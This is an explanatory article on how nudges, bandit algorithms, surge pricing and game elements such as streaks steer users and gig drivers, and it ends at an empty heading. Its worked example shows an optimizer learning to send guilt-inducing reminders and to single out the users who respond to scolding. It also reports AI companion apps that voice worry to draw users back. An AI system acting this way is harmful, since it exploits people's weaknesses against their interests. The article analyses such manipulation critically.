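# How automated systems learn to steer people through incentives and choice design

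## How a system learns what makes people act

Many online services let software decide what each person sees, when a reminder arrives, what a ride costs and how much a job pays. Much of this software adjusts its decisions based on how people respond. It sends a message more often if that message brings more users back to an app, and it replaces an offer that few drivers accept. Over time, such a system can learn to steer people in ways nobody at the company planned. The subject draws on behavioural economics, which studies how people actually make decisions, and on machine learning, in which programs improve using data instead of following only hand-written rules.

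### Nudges and incentives

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Nudge*, by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008). Its opening example is an imaginary school cafeteria, where children take more or fewer desserts depending on whether the director puts them first or last in the line. The book uses the term "choice architect" for anyone who organises the setting in which other people decide. Choice architecture is the presentation, order, timing and default settings of the options. No arrangement is neutral, because the food has to go in some order. The 25% swing in consumption that the book attributes to the cafeteria is also imaginary, but other examples are real. Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam etched a fly into its urinals, and its staff found that spillage fell by 80%.

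A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food or taxing sweets is not. The tax is an example of incentive design, which means setting prices, pay, bonuses and penalties to change what people do. A taxi firm that pays extra for Friday nights is using incentive design. If it also puts the Friday shift at the top of the sign-up sheet, it is adding a nudge.

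Thaler and Sunstein wanted choice architects to leave people better off by their own judgment, but the definition doesn't require it. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) distinguishes helpful defaults from self-serving ones. Its examples include magazine subscriptions that renew automatically, where the same inertia that can raise retirement savings keeps people paying for magazines they do not read.

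### Optimizers, rewards and bandits

In the cafeteria, a person thinks of an arrangement and tries it out. An optimizer is a system that automates the trying by repeatedly changing its actions to raise a measured score, called its reward. For example, software that swaps the headlines on a news site to get more clicks might receive a reward of one point for a click and zero otherwise. An optimizer's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. People can write a policy by hand ("remind anyone who has not opened the app by six in the evening"), or the system can learn one.

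The simplest learning optimizer is a bandit, an algorithm that tries several options, observes the immediate reward of each and shifts towards the best. The name comes from slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits, and from a gambler who faces a row of them without knowing which pays most. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that each round reveals only the reward of the chosen option, so a gambler who settles on the first decent machine never finds out that another pays more. A bandit therefore has to divide its rounds between exploring, which gathers information, and exploiting, which uses the information it already has.

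The options can be almost anything. Slivkins's examples include page layouts, advertisements, the price of a song and paid work. A crowdsourcing platform, which farms out small tasks to workers online, can use a bandit to decide which tasks to offer to which workers and at what price, with a reward of one for each task completed well enough. The same mathematics therefore applies to both choice architecture and incentive design, because a bandit can try different rates of pay just as it tries different headlines.

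### Two reminders, step by step

Suppose an exercise app has two reminders for people who have not opened it today. One is neutral ("Time for your workout") and the other uses guilt ("You are letting yourself down again"). The neutral reminder brings back 10% of the people who receive it and the guilt-inducing one brings back 12%, but nobody at the company knows these rates. The reward is 1 if the user opens the app that day and 0 if not.

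A common way to run such a bandit is Thompson sampling, which was developed in 1933 to allocate patients in clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix among its users. The program keeps a count of successes and a count of failures for each message, both starting at one. Each time it sends a message, it follows these steps:

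1. For each message, the program draws at random a return rate that would be plausible given its counts. The draws come from a beta distribution, a curve that centres on successes divided by successes plus failures. The curve is wide when the counts are small and narrows as they grow.
2. The program sends the message with the higher draw.
3. If the user comes back, it adds one to that message's successes; otherwise it adds one to that message's failures. The other message's counts stay as they are.

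At the start every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible for both messages, so the choice is a coin toss. Say that after 200 sends each message has gone out 100 times, and that 10 people have come back after the neutral one and 12 after the other. The counts now stand at 11 and 91 for the neutral message and at 13 and 89 for its rival. That is thin evidence. Plausible rates run from about 6% to 17% for the neutral message and from about 7% to 20% for the guilt-inducing one, so the neutral message still gets the higher draw about a third of the time. As the counts grow, the two curves pull apart:

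| Neutral: sent / came back | Guilt: sent / came back | Chance that the next reminder uses guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 50% |
| 100 / 10 | 100 / 12 | 67% |
| 500 / 50 | 1,500 / 180 | 88% |
| 1,000 / 100 | 9,000 / 1,080 | 97% |

These counts follow the true rates exactly. Counts from a real run would vary by chance, and early results could favour the neutral message for a while. But the overall direction is reliable. By the last row the app has had 1,180 returns, compared with about 1,000 if it had sent only the neutral message.

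None of the three steps refers to the wording of the messages. The program treats them as option A and option B, and only a human reader could describe one as guilt-inducing. The program also doesn't record anything that happens after the day a message is sent. Suppose that one in a thousand people who get the neutral message delete the app within a week, compared with ten in a thousand who get the guilt-inducing one. The company then loses 90 users after sending 9,000 guilt-inducing reminders. Some of those users ignored the message, and the program scored them zero, the same as people who were just busy that evening. Others opened the app, felt scolded and deleted it a few days later, but the program had counted them as successes.

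### Different users, later rewards

A contextual bandit also takes in facts about the situation before it chooses. It aims to learn a policy that matches each kind of user with the option that works best on them, rather than finding a single best option for everyone. A shopkeeper does the same after learning that regulars buy on a recommendation and tourists buy on a discount.

Suppose half the app's users have exercised daily for months and half are newcomers. The neutral message brings back 10% of each group. The guilt-inducing message brings back 18% of the regulars, who have a habit they can feel guilty about breaking, but only 6% of the newcomers. Its average is still 12%, so a plain bandit ends up sending it to nearly everybody. The simplest contextual bandit keeps separate counts for the two groups and runs the same three steps within each. It ends up sending the guilt-inducing message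 to the regulars and the neutral one to the newcomers, which raises the overall return rate to 14%.

This benefits newcomers, because the system no longer scolds them. But it has also identified the people who respond to scolding. It would identify them just as readily if the predictor were opening the app at three in the morning, even though its data don't record sleeplessness or anxiety.

The other change is to count later rewards. A system's horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards. A café owner who looks only at today's takings may water the soup, while one who looks at the year's takings has reason not to. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, a system may choose present actions for their later effects. At the uninstall rates above, every hundred guilt-inducing reminders gain two returns over the neutral message but lose 0.9 of a user. If a lost user would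 otherwise have come back three more times, the lost returns come to 2.7, more than the two gained, and a system that counted them would drop the guilt-inducing message.

A longer horizon can remove one harmful tactic but make room for new ones. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a recommender, the software that picks the next video or post, cannot make a person addicted in a single step, but a capable system optimizing over many steps could try to shift a user gradually towards heavier use. Whatever the horizon, the company chooses the rewards, and a user who stays out of unease counts as much as one who stays out of pleasure.

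### Designed and learned steering

The exercise app influences its users in two ways. The guilt-inducing reminder is designed steering, which is influence whose form a person chose and wrote into the system. A copywriter wrote the message and somebody approved it. But no one decided that it should make up 97% of sends, or that it should go to long-standing users and not newcomers. The system found that pattern by itself because it raised the reward, which makes it learned steering. The app mixes the two kinds, as most real products do, because the company still chose the reward and the messages the system could try. If the app also generated its own wording, more of the steering would be learned.

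Carroll and colleagues focus on systems that come to manipulate people without their designers intending it. One example is a recommender that leads viewers into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put in. They add that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. That seems right, because a company can foresee that a system searching for whatever raises its score may find people's weak points, even if it cannot foresee which ones. Here, "learned exploitation" means learned steering that works through a weakness in how people decide and leaves them worse off.

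In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that if people depart from rational choice in systematic ways, firms will profit from it, as they do with prices that end in 99 cents. A firm that held back could lose out to its rivals. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) summed up their idea as "nudging for profit" and applied it to a market where people shop through devices that record what they do. People differ in which biases they have and how strong those biases are, and a firm with enough data could find out which ones each customer has.

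Calo imagined a two-stage method. A firm would model what a rational customer would do, then search millions of transactions for departures from that model. He conceded that the modelling would probably be infeasible, since what is rational for a young investor may not be for an old one, and suggested that firms could instead look for departures from *typical* behaviour and mark the profitable ones. If people paid more for silver jewellery after a power cut, for example, a firm could use that fact without learning why. This was largely a forecast, and it overestimated the difficulty. The bandit in the exercise app works with only two messages and a score, without a model of the rational customer or even the typical one.

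Two years later, the legal scholar Karen Yeung gave the name "hypernudge" to a nudge that software keeps adjusting for each person, based on that person's responses and on trends across the whole population. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) contrasts a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. A driver can ignore either, but the hump is the same for everyone and slows ambulances too, whereas Google Maps works out a new route as soon as the driver misses a turn. A hump also acts on only a car or two at a time, while one change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

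Yeung's example shows that adapting to a person is not wrong in itself, since most drivers want to arrive sooner and the map helps them do it. The concept does not cover a system that learns what to pay each worker, even though such a system learns in the same way, because a nudge by definition leaves economic incentives largely unchanged.

### Three grades of evidence

Describing how a system could learn to exploit people is much easier than showing that one has. The evidence, from strongest to weakest, comes from field data, laboratory experiments with people, and simulation.

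Field data record what people did while using a real service. They are the best guide to whether steering happens outside the laboratory and how large its effects are. They are scarce because outsiders can rarely study a deployed recommender without its owner's permission, and Carroll and colleagues note that owners seldom allow research that might embarrass them. Even good field data may show that behaviour changed but not which part of the system changed it.

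In a simulation, a program stands in for the person. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, simulated a user who chose between two options a hundred times. Each option had to carry a reward on exactly 25 of the trials, and they tried to place the rewards so that the user picked the first option as often as possible. Putting that option's rewards early, as a psychologist's rule of thumb about first impressions would suggest, led the user to choose it 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. A schedule optimized against a mathematical model of the user reached 64%, and a neural network that placed each reward in response to the user's earlier choices reached 70%. When they optimized the schedules for the wrong model of the user, these last two figures dropped to 53% and 52%, which shows that a simulated result depends on how accurately the program models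 the person.

Laboratory experiments use real people, usually on a small and artificial task. Dan and Loewenstein turned their problem into an open contest with human participants, and reported the outcome with Ori Plonsky in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025). Mathematical models shifted people's choices more effectively than psychological intuition, according to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*. This shows that the method can work on people, but leaves open how well it works when they have money at stake, a reason to be suspicious and the option of closing the app.

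Even complete field data on the exercise app would not show why the extra two users in every hundred returned. Some may be glad of the push, and others may have opened the app only to get rid of a bad feeling, but the return rate is the same either way. Carroll and colleagues found neither an agreed definition of manipulation by AI systems nor reliable tools for measuring it, so neither the company nor outsiders have a settled way to tell when this kind of influence counts as manipulation.

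## Surge pricing and where drivers go

Uber, the ride-hailing company, cannot order its drivers to go to a particular place, because they are independent contractors who use their own cars and log in when they like. When a concert ends and thousands of people want to go home at once, the company needs another way to bring cars to the area. Since 2012 it has used surge pricing, which raises fares where requests exceed the supply of free cars and pays drivers more for those trips. This combines incentive design, in the form of higher pay, with choice architecture, in the form of a map that shows drivers where to find it.

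### From shortage to map

Surge pricing was originally a multiplier on the standard fare. At a multiplier of 1.8, a $10 trip cost the passenger $18, and the driver received $14.40 instead of $8 after Uber's 20% commission. Uber justified the system by saying that higher fares would lead some passengers to wait or travel another way, leaving more cars for the rest, and would attract more drivers.

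Much of what outsiders know about the calculation comes from *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2015), an audit by computer scientists at Northeastern University. They opened 43 passenger accounts and wrote a script that imitated the app. Every five seconds, the script sent a location from each account and received the eight nearest cars, the estimated wait and the current multiplier. The accounts covered midtown Manhattan for two weeks in April 2015 and then downtown San Francisco for two more. A car that vanished from the data had probably picked someone up, but its driver might also have logged off, so the count of vanished cars gave an upper limit on trips. When the researchers tested the method on a replay of New York's 2013 taxi records, it detected 97% of the cars and 95% of the pick-ups.

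The audit found that Uber divided each city into areas, probably by hand, judging from their odd shapes. Each area had its own price multiplier, which the system updated every five minutes. The multiplier rose when pick-ups used nearly all the available cars and when waits grew longer. Prices were above normal 14% of the time in midtown Manhattan and 57% of the time in downtown San Francisco. About 40% of surges lasted five minutes, another 20% lasted ten, and fewer than one in ten lasted more than twenty. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the next multiplier from the current one, the wait and the balance of cars. Their best model, for San Francisco's rush hours, explained 57% of the variation, and the others about 40%.

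The grid later became much finer. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2020, conference draft) reports that by spring 2017 Uber was setting prices in Houston for hexagons about 400 metres across and changing them roughly every two minutes. Uber now says that prices depend mainly on current driver availability and rider demand, but also on "forecasted market conditions". Its staff can cap prices in an emergency, and it says that a rider's identity does not affect the price.

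Drivers see surges as colours on a map, from light orange for a small increase to dark red for a large one. Depending on the city, the trip offer shows a multiplier, an added sum or a total fare that includes the surge, according to Uber's *How surge pricing works*.

### Whether drivers follow the map

*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, two of whom were Uber employees, compares two nights in New York. As the crowd left an Ariana Grande concert at Madison Square Garden in March 2015, the number of people opening the app nearby rose to four times its usual level. The surge multiplier moved between 1 and 1.8, the number of active drivers as much as doubled, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes. On New Year's Eve, a fault switched off surge pricing across the city for 26 minutes. The multiplier fell from 2.7 to 1, and most people who wanted a ride could not get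 one.

This is weak evidence about drivers. The New Year's Eve fault also stopped Uber from recording how many of them were working. Hall and colleagues concede that drivers may have gone to the concert because they knew it was about to end, and full arenas attract taxis even without surge pricing.

A better test came when a different fault stopped the map working for some of Uber's drivers in ten large cities while others could still see it. *Surge pricing moves Uber's driver-partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018) compared how behaviour changed in the two groups, a difference-in-differences method that cancels out anything affecting both. Seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. It drew them towards higher prices and raised their revenue on surged trips by up to 70%. The first figure is a wide range and the second is a maximum,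 so neither gives the effect on a typical driver. The comparison does isolate the effect of the display, because the fault hid the map without removing the demand for rides.

The Northeastern audit found a less consistent pattern. It compared times when neighbouring areas had equal multipliers with times when one area's multiplier was at least 0.2 higher. In all six areas with enough data, the share of newly appearing cars rose during a surge, by 3.7% on average. But the share of cars leaving also rose in five of the six, and movement in from neighbouring areas rose in three and fell in three. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher prices put passengers off, so drivers are idle and free to go elsewhere, and that heavy traffic may keep other drivers out.

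The two findings are compatible. Lu and colleagues compared drivers who could see the map with drivers who could not, so their study better shows how the map affects an individual driver. The audit could not follow individual drivers, because each car got a new identity whenever it came online, but it better shows what a driver was likely to find on arrival.

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) draws on about 1,350 items collected from five online driver forums over nine months and interviews with seven drivers. Some drivers reported converging on a surging area only for the surge to end because their arrival had relieved the shortage. Others reached a zone with a surge multiplier of 3.5 but got a request at 1.5, because the multiplier depends on the passenger's location and a request can come from the next zone. One driver wrote, "Waiting in this surge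 for 30 min and not one ping!!!" The standard advice to newcomers was "Don't chase the surge".

People who post on such forums may be unhappier than most drivers, as Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge, but the audit's timings support them on this point. If 60% of surges last ten minutes or less, a driver ten minutes away who sets off as soon as the map changes colour will miss most of them.

There is less evidence on whether surge pricing makes people work longer. A large Chinese ride-hailing company introduced it in two cities at different times, so researchers could compare them. *The effects of surge pricing on driver behavior in the ride-sharing market* (2023) reports that drivers' weekly revenue went up. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily leave drivers better off, since extra hours take time and fuel, and the average may not reflect every driver's experience. In a study of drivers in Guangzhou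 and Shenzhen, described in the South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, part-timers who picked the best trips benefited and were motivated to work more, while full-timers grew discouraged and earned less.

Surge pricing can make a large difference to a driver's income. MPR News' *Uber plans to kill surge pricing, though drivers say it makes job worth it* (2016) reports on two drivers who shared their pay records. One earned about a quarter of his take-home pay, nearly $700 a month, from surge fares. The other made about $11 an hour when there was little surge and $16 or $17 in weeks with a lot of it.

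### Why a multiplier rewards refusing short trips

Surge pricing also affects which trips drivers accept. In *Driver Surge Pricing*, Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) proved that a surge multiplier can reward drivers for turning down short trips, because a trip pays the rate in force when it begins, even if the surge ends partway through.

Suppose ordinary work pays $30 an hour, the rate has just doubled, and the surge will end in ten minutes. A driver who takes a 10-minute trip earns $10 for it and then $25 for fifty minutes of ordinary work, or $35 over the hour. A driver who takes a 60-minute trip earns the doubled rate throughout, or $60. If the surge instead paid a flat bonus of $5 per trip, both drivers would earn $35. The short trip would pay $10, followed by $25 of ordinary work, and the long trip would pay $30 plus the bonus.

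A driver offered a short trip cannot swap it for a long one, but can refuse it and hope a long request comes. Suppose a long request would arrive after five minutes and fill the rest of the hour. At the doubled rate, that trip earns $55. If no request comes before the surge ends, the driver has wasted ten minutes and makes $25. Refusing the short trip therefore pays, on average, whenever the chance of a long request is better than one in three. With the flat bonus, the long trip would earn $32.50, less than the $35 from taking the short one, so refusing never pays.

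When drivers refuse trips, riders are left waiting and other drivers get the unwanted trips. When the paper appeared, many drivers could not see a trip's length before pick-up, and some phoned the passenger to ask or cancelled at the kerb.

Garg and Nazerzadeh call a pay scheme "incentive compatible" if a driver earns most by accepting every request. When conditions never change, a constant rate per minute has this property. Once surges come and go at random, it can fail in both directions: a driver may gain by refusing short trips during a surge and long trips outside one, because a long ordinary trip may use up the next surge. They derived a formula for surge pay that removes the problem:

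w(τ) = mτ + z·q(τ)

Here τ is the length of the trip, m is a rate per unit of time, z is a fixed sum of money, and q(τ) is the probability that the surge is off when the trip ends. This probability climbs quickly and then levels off. If surges average 15 minutes and the gaps between them average an hour, it is about 45% for a 10-minute trip, 73% for a 30-minute trip and 80% for a 60-minute trip. The second term is therefore less than twice as large for a 60-minute trip as for a 10-minute one, so a flat bonus comes close to matching it.

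They tested the idea on 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers at RideAustin, a nonprofit service in Texas that used a multiplier. For each trip, they estimated how much accepting it had changed the driver's earnings over the next 90 minutes, then recalculated the pay with a flat bonus that cost the same overall at each surge level. The multiplier underpaid drivers for short trips, and the bonus largely corrected this. RideAustin never paid the bonus, so the comparison assumes that drivers would have behaved the same way under it. The bonus's advantage also depends on surges being short, and the multiplier may work better if a surge lasts all day.

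Nazerzadeh was working at both Uber and the University of Southern California, and the theory informed Uber's change from a surge multiplier to an added dollar amount. The driver's map then showed labels such as "$7.8" instead of "1.6x".

### Who gains and who loses

To find out who benefits overall, one has to know what would happen without surge pricing. Castillo (2025), in the published version of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber's data to build a model of riders deciding whether to request a trip, drivers deciding when and where to work, and the app matching them. Running the model with surge pricing switched off gives the comparison, in which fares depend only on distance and time and Uber chooses their general level. The results are percentages of gross revenue:

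| Effect of surge pricing | Published version, 2025 | Conference draft, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | +2.15% | +3.53% |
| Riders | +3.57% | +6.98% |
| Drivers | −0.98% | −1.97% |
| Platform's current profits | −0.50% | −1.42% |

In an October 2020 draft, Castillo estimated the total gain at 1.59% and the riders' gain at 5.25%. Riders still gain and drivers still lose in the published version, but both effects are only about half as large.

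The conference draft, based on about half a million trips in Houston when Uber had no ride-hailing rival there, gives three reasons why surge pricing helps riders but hurts drivers. During a shortage, surge pricing gives the cars to the riders who will pay most for them, but a driver earns the same from any passenger on a given trip. Shorter pick-ups save time for everyone, but riders in a hurry value that time more than drivers do. Finally, in the model, Uber would set a high price to avoid shortages if it could set only one price level. Surge pricing lets it charge less on average, which benefits riders at the drivers' expense. The drivers' loss therefore depends partly on an assumption about what Uber would charge if it could not vary its prices.

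In the published version, drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women. The earlier draft found that surge pricing favours people who drive at busy times and lowers earnings at quiet times, and someone who drives all day works through both. The average loss is small, about 11 cents a trip at the draft's implied average fare of about $11.60. But the draft also put drivers' hourly earnings, after driving costs, only slightly above the minimum wage.

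### An honest signal and an uncertain forecast

Even with those losses, there is a strong case that surge pricing is an honest way to steer people. The map gives drivers information they cannot see for themselves, such as how many passengers are waiting two kilometres away. If it shows an extra $7.80, the company pays an extra $7.80 for a trip from that area, and a driver who would rather stay put can ignore it. Surge pricing works because drivers want to be paid more, unlike the exercise app's reminder, which worked by making people feel guilty.

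Surge pricing also keeps a shortage of drivers from getting worse. In *Surge pricing solves the wild goose chase*, Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2018) explain that when demand exceeds supply at a fixed price, the app can run out of nearby cars and send drivers to distant passengers. Drivers then spend more time on unpaid pick-ups, earn less and log off, which deepens the shortage. A permanently high price would also break this cycle, and Castillo and his colleagues expect that a ban on surge pricing would lead to such a price. Authorities banned surge pricing in Las Vegas in 2020, during the Covid emergency. Uber says service became so unreliable that the governor created an exemption.

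This defence is stronger for a price that already applies than for a forecast. Uber's *Earnings Heatmap* (2022) introduced grey zones to the driver's map in some US cities, with darker grey for higher expected earnings over the next hour and dollar signs on some of the zones. Uber based the forecasts on four weeks of past earnings and current conditions. Any driver who gets a trip in an orange zone earns more, but Uber states in the notes at the foot of the announcement that the grey-zone forecasts are not a guarantee.

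A forecast can also become less useful when many drivers follow it. If ten drivers normally share twenty trips an hour in a district, each gets two. If the map attracts ten more drivers but no more passengers, each gets one, and the drivers who followed the forecast have also paid for the petrol to get there.

Rosenblat and Stark had found a similar problem years earlier. Uber often used the same language for measured and predicted demand, including in messages to drivers who were about to log off. One driver who had already gone out to work asked why the company had promised the biggest night of the year "when everything is dead". A support agent replied, reasonably, that predictions based on previous years would never be completely accurate.

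Even if the forecasts are uncertain, drivers may well do better following the grey zones than guessing. Uber could use its records to test this by comparing what drivers earned after following a forecast, minus the cost of getting there, with what similar drivers earned who never saw it.

### The designed and learned parts

People designed most of the steering in this history. People at Uber decided to vary the price, chose the colours of the map and seem to have drawn the early surge areas. The switch from a multiplier to an added sum followed a mathematical argument about drivers' incentives. A fixed rule, like a thermostat's, could have produced even the rise and fall of the multiplier in 2015 without any learning, although the auditors could not see the code.

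Uber has since described more learned components. Its job advertisement *Staff Machine Learning Engineer* refers to models behind "real-time driver pricing" and to optimization with several objectives at once. *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, by Uber engineers, describes using reinforcement learning to match drivers with riders in a way that improves the balance between them. This matching also moves drivers, since every trip leaves the car somewhere new, but the colours on the map don't show this effect.

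Learning to predict demand is different from learning how drivers respond to pay. A system that only predicts demand can be accurate without affecting anyone, and a designer decides to show its output as dollar signs. But if a pricing system were rewarded for both filling requests and keeping costs low, it could learn the smallest bonus that still brings a car to each place. It would then have learned to steer drivers, even if the map looked the same to them.

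## Targets, streaks and other game elements

Surge pricing gives drivers a reason to go to a particular place. Ride-hailing companies also want drivers to keep working, so their apps borrow from video games and show drivers a target to reach, a progress bar or a rank to keep. Designers call this gamification, and language courses, meditation apps and AI companions use it on their customers too. The game elements that pay money are incentive design, and the rest are choice architecture.

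### How the devices work

A threshold bonus pays a lump sum for completing a set number of trips. Suppose a trip earns $10 and the app offers an extra $60 for 40 trips in a week. The bonus adds $1.50 a trip when spread over all 40. But a driver who has done 30 would average $16 on each of the remaining ten, and a driver who has done 39 would make $70 on the last one. Even a perfectly rational driver would therefore push on towards the end. People also tend to work harder as a reward gets closer, which psychologists call the goal gradient. Sinchaisri's *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers* uses this effect to explain why threshold bonuses affect behaviour differently from a flat rise in pay.

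When a driver tries to log off, the app shows a message that they are only a few dollars short of a certain sum. Drivers earn nothing beyond the ordinary fare for reaching that sum, so the message works only on those who care about the number itself.

Some apps offer the next trip before the current one ends. This makes continuing the default, so stopping takes a decision, as with a magazine subscription that renews automatically.

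Badges cost a company almost nothing and appeal to pride. Uber's drivers could earn them for anything from excellent service to an entertaining ride, according to *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers* (Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri, 2023). Tiers such as gold and platinum also give people a status to work towards.

A streak is a count of consecutive days or tasks. The meditation app Headspace resets the count to zero after a missed day, which makes giving up feel like a loss, as *The ABC of digital health* (2026) explains. Marketing researchers have documented 101 examples of streaks in apps, including Snapchat, Wordle and Duolingo, according to Scientific American's *Why Keeping a Streak Boosts Your Motivation*. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of AI companion apps, found a similar incentive in Replika, Linky and Paradot, which give users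 in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Some apps that offer no daily reward have the companion express worry when the user has been away.

### The 2017 investigation of Uber

In the best-known account of these methods, *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*, Scheiber (2017) reported for the New York Times that Uber employed hundreds of social scientists and data scientists and was experimenting with video game techniques to influence when, where and how long drivers worked.

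When one driver tried to log off, the app showed that he was $10 short of $330 in net earnings, with a prompt to confirm that he wanted to stop. The button to keep driving was already highlighted. There was no reward for reaching $330.

Uber also experimented with new drivers, who received a signing bonus after 25 rides. Its data scientists had found that drivers who reached 25 rides were much less likely to quit, so offices in some cities began sending encouragement along the way, such as congratulations on being almost halfway there. Some male managers texted drivers under a woman's name because they had found that the mostly male drivers responded better.

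Uber also sent drivers their next trip before they had dropped off the current passenger. *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers* (Shen, 2017), a summary of the investigation for Fortune, repeats the newspaper's comparison with Netflix, which loads the next episode as soon as one ends. The comparison is only partly fair, because a queued trip can spare the driver an unpaid wait, while a queued episode makes the viewer lose an hour of sleep. Queued trips can also leave no time for a toilet break, and Uber added a pause button after drivers complained about this.

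Uber's spokesman, Michael Amodeo, replied that the company shows drivers where demand is high or offers incentives to drive more, but that any driver can stop "literally at the tap of a button". Drivers can stop, but people can ignore any nudge, so this doesn't settle whether the log-off message was fair.

Uber and Lyft still use many of these elements. *How Behavioral Scientists Help Gamify the Driver Rideshare Experience*, an article on the drivers' trade site The Rideshare Guy, lists tiers in Uber Pro and Lyft Rewards, progress bars, and threshold bonuses that Uber calls Quests and Lyft calls Challenges. The list does not include the log-off message about earnings. The article also says that thresholds may adjust to each driver's past behaviour so that they feel achievable, but it gives no evidence for this.

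### Do drivers work to a daily target?

The $330 message makes sense only if some drivers decide when to stop based on how much they have earned. Economists have argued about whether they do since the 1990s.

According to the standard theory, people work more when pay is higher, so a taxi driver should work long hours on a busy day and go home early on a slow one. A driver with a daily income target does the opposite. If the target is $240 and the driver makes $30 an hour on Monday and $20 an hour on Tuesday, the driver works 8 hours on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, earning $480 in total. Working 10 hours each day would have earned $500 for the same 20 hours. Income targeting therefore leaves drivers worse off by their own standards, at least if every hour of work is equally tiring.

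In 1997 Colin Camerer and three colleagues, including Richard Thaler, reported that New York taxi drivers worked substantially fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Henry Farber later studied a different set of New York drivers and, according to Allon and colleagues, found that they became more likely to stop once they reached their apparent target, but concluded that the result was not robust. In 2011 Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng proposed that drivers have one target for income and another for hours, and that whichever they reach later has more influence on when they stop. In 2021 Neil Thakral and Linh Tô again found that drivers target income, after accounting for hours worked, and that recent earnings had the strongest effect.

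Findings about taxi drivers may not apply to Uber drivers. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) notes that taxi drivers often have to hand over the car at a set time and pay a fixed fee for it, while ride-hailing drivers set their own hours and give up a share of each fare. In a 2016 study of Uber drivers, Michael Sheldon found that they worked more when pay was higher, and that this effect grew as they gained experience. If drivers do become less likely to aim for income targets with experience, the log-off message would work best on new drivers.

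Allon and colleagues had unusually good data for testing these theories. They worked with a ride-hailing company in New York that paid most of its drivers a guaranteed hourly rate, and followed several thousand drivers for 358 days from October 2016. Lomboy (2019), writing for the Wharton School, names the company as Via. Earlier researchers had usually seen only the trips drivers made. Allon and colleagues also knew what the company had offered drivers who did not work, so they could separate the decision to work from the decision about how long to work.

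In the raw data, a smaller share of drivers accepted an offer of $65 an hour than $45, perhaps because the company sent its best offers to people who had stopped driving. After correcting for this, Allon and colleagues found partial support for both sides of the old argument. Higher pay made drivers more likely to work and led them to work longer, as the standard theory predicts. But with pay and hours held constant, drivers were less likely to continue the more they had already earned that day or week.

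The researchers also found that drivers who had worked longer were more likely to keep working, which they call inertia. They had expected drivers to tire as the hours mounted. Nobody can observe a driver's private target, and earnings so far are only a stand-in for it. Fatigue could explain part of the earnings effect, though it fits badly with the finding on hours.

These results make it plausible that the log-off message and the queued trip keep drivers working. A new target just beyond the driver's own would counteract the urge to stop, and a queued trip would make use of inertia. Allon and colleagues tested neither device, so the results do not show that either works. In their simulation, a company that took both tendencies into account when setting pay got 22% more working time for the same money.

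### What happened when GitHub removed its streaks

Better evidence on streaks comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Until May 2016, every profile had counters showing the person's longest run of consecutive days with a contribution and their current run. GitHub removed both counters without warning on 19 May.

Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, treated the removal as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one thing for a large group. They studied 433,138 developers who had made at least 100 code contributions and whose location they could infer. They needed the location because a streak depends on when midnight falls. They used more than 290 million contributions to reconstruct the streak that each developer had, or would have had, on every day.

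| Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 14-day streaks that went on past 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Average length of streaks over 14 days | 26 days | 22 days |
| Days with a single contribution, within streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, all developers | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| Share made at weekends, developers with a streak of 20 days or more | 24.3% | 24.0% |

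The first two rows compare streaks that began in early 2016 with streaks that began in early 2017. The other rows compare the year before the change with the year after.

Long streaks became much rarer after the counter was removed. Some people seem to have sustained theirs by making just one contribution on some days. Near the end of long streaks, more than 40% of days had only one contribution while the counter existed, compared with about 36% afterwards. Moldon and colleagues doubt that these minimal contributions were worth much. A developer could have kept a streak alive by fixing one spelling mistake just before midnight.

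The weekend effect is much weaker. A statistical model of the weeks around the change showed a larger drop than the table does, but it also showed similar drops when the researchers pretended the change had happened in September or October.

Streaks also seem to have spread between friends. Before the change, 38.6% of developers with a streak of eight days or more had a mutual follower who also had one. A year later, 26.5% did. Part of that fall occurred because there were fewer streaks overall. On a measure that accounts for this, clustering fell by about half for streaks of 32 days or more but hardly changed for eight-day streaks.

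Everyone lost the counters at once, so the study had no control group, and other changes between 2016 and 2017 could account for some of the difference. But one of the largest drops in streaks in three years came immediately after the removal, which a slow trend would not easily explain. GitHub kept a coloured calendar of each person's activity, so developers could still work out their streaks, and the comparison may understate the counters' effect.

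### When a streak breaks

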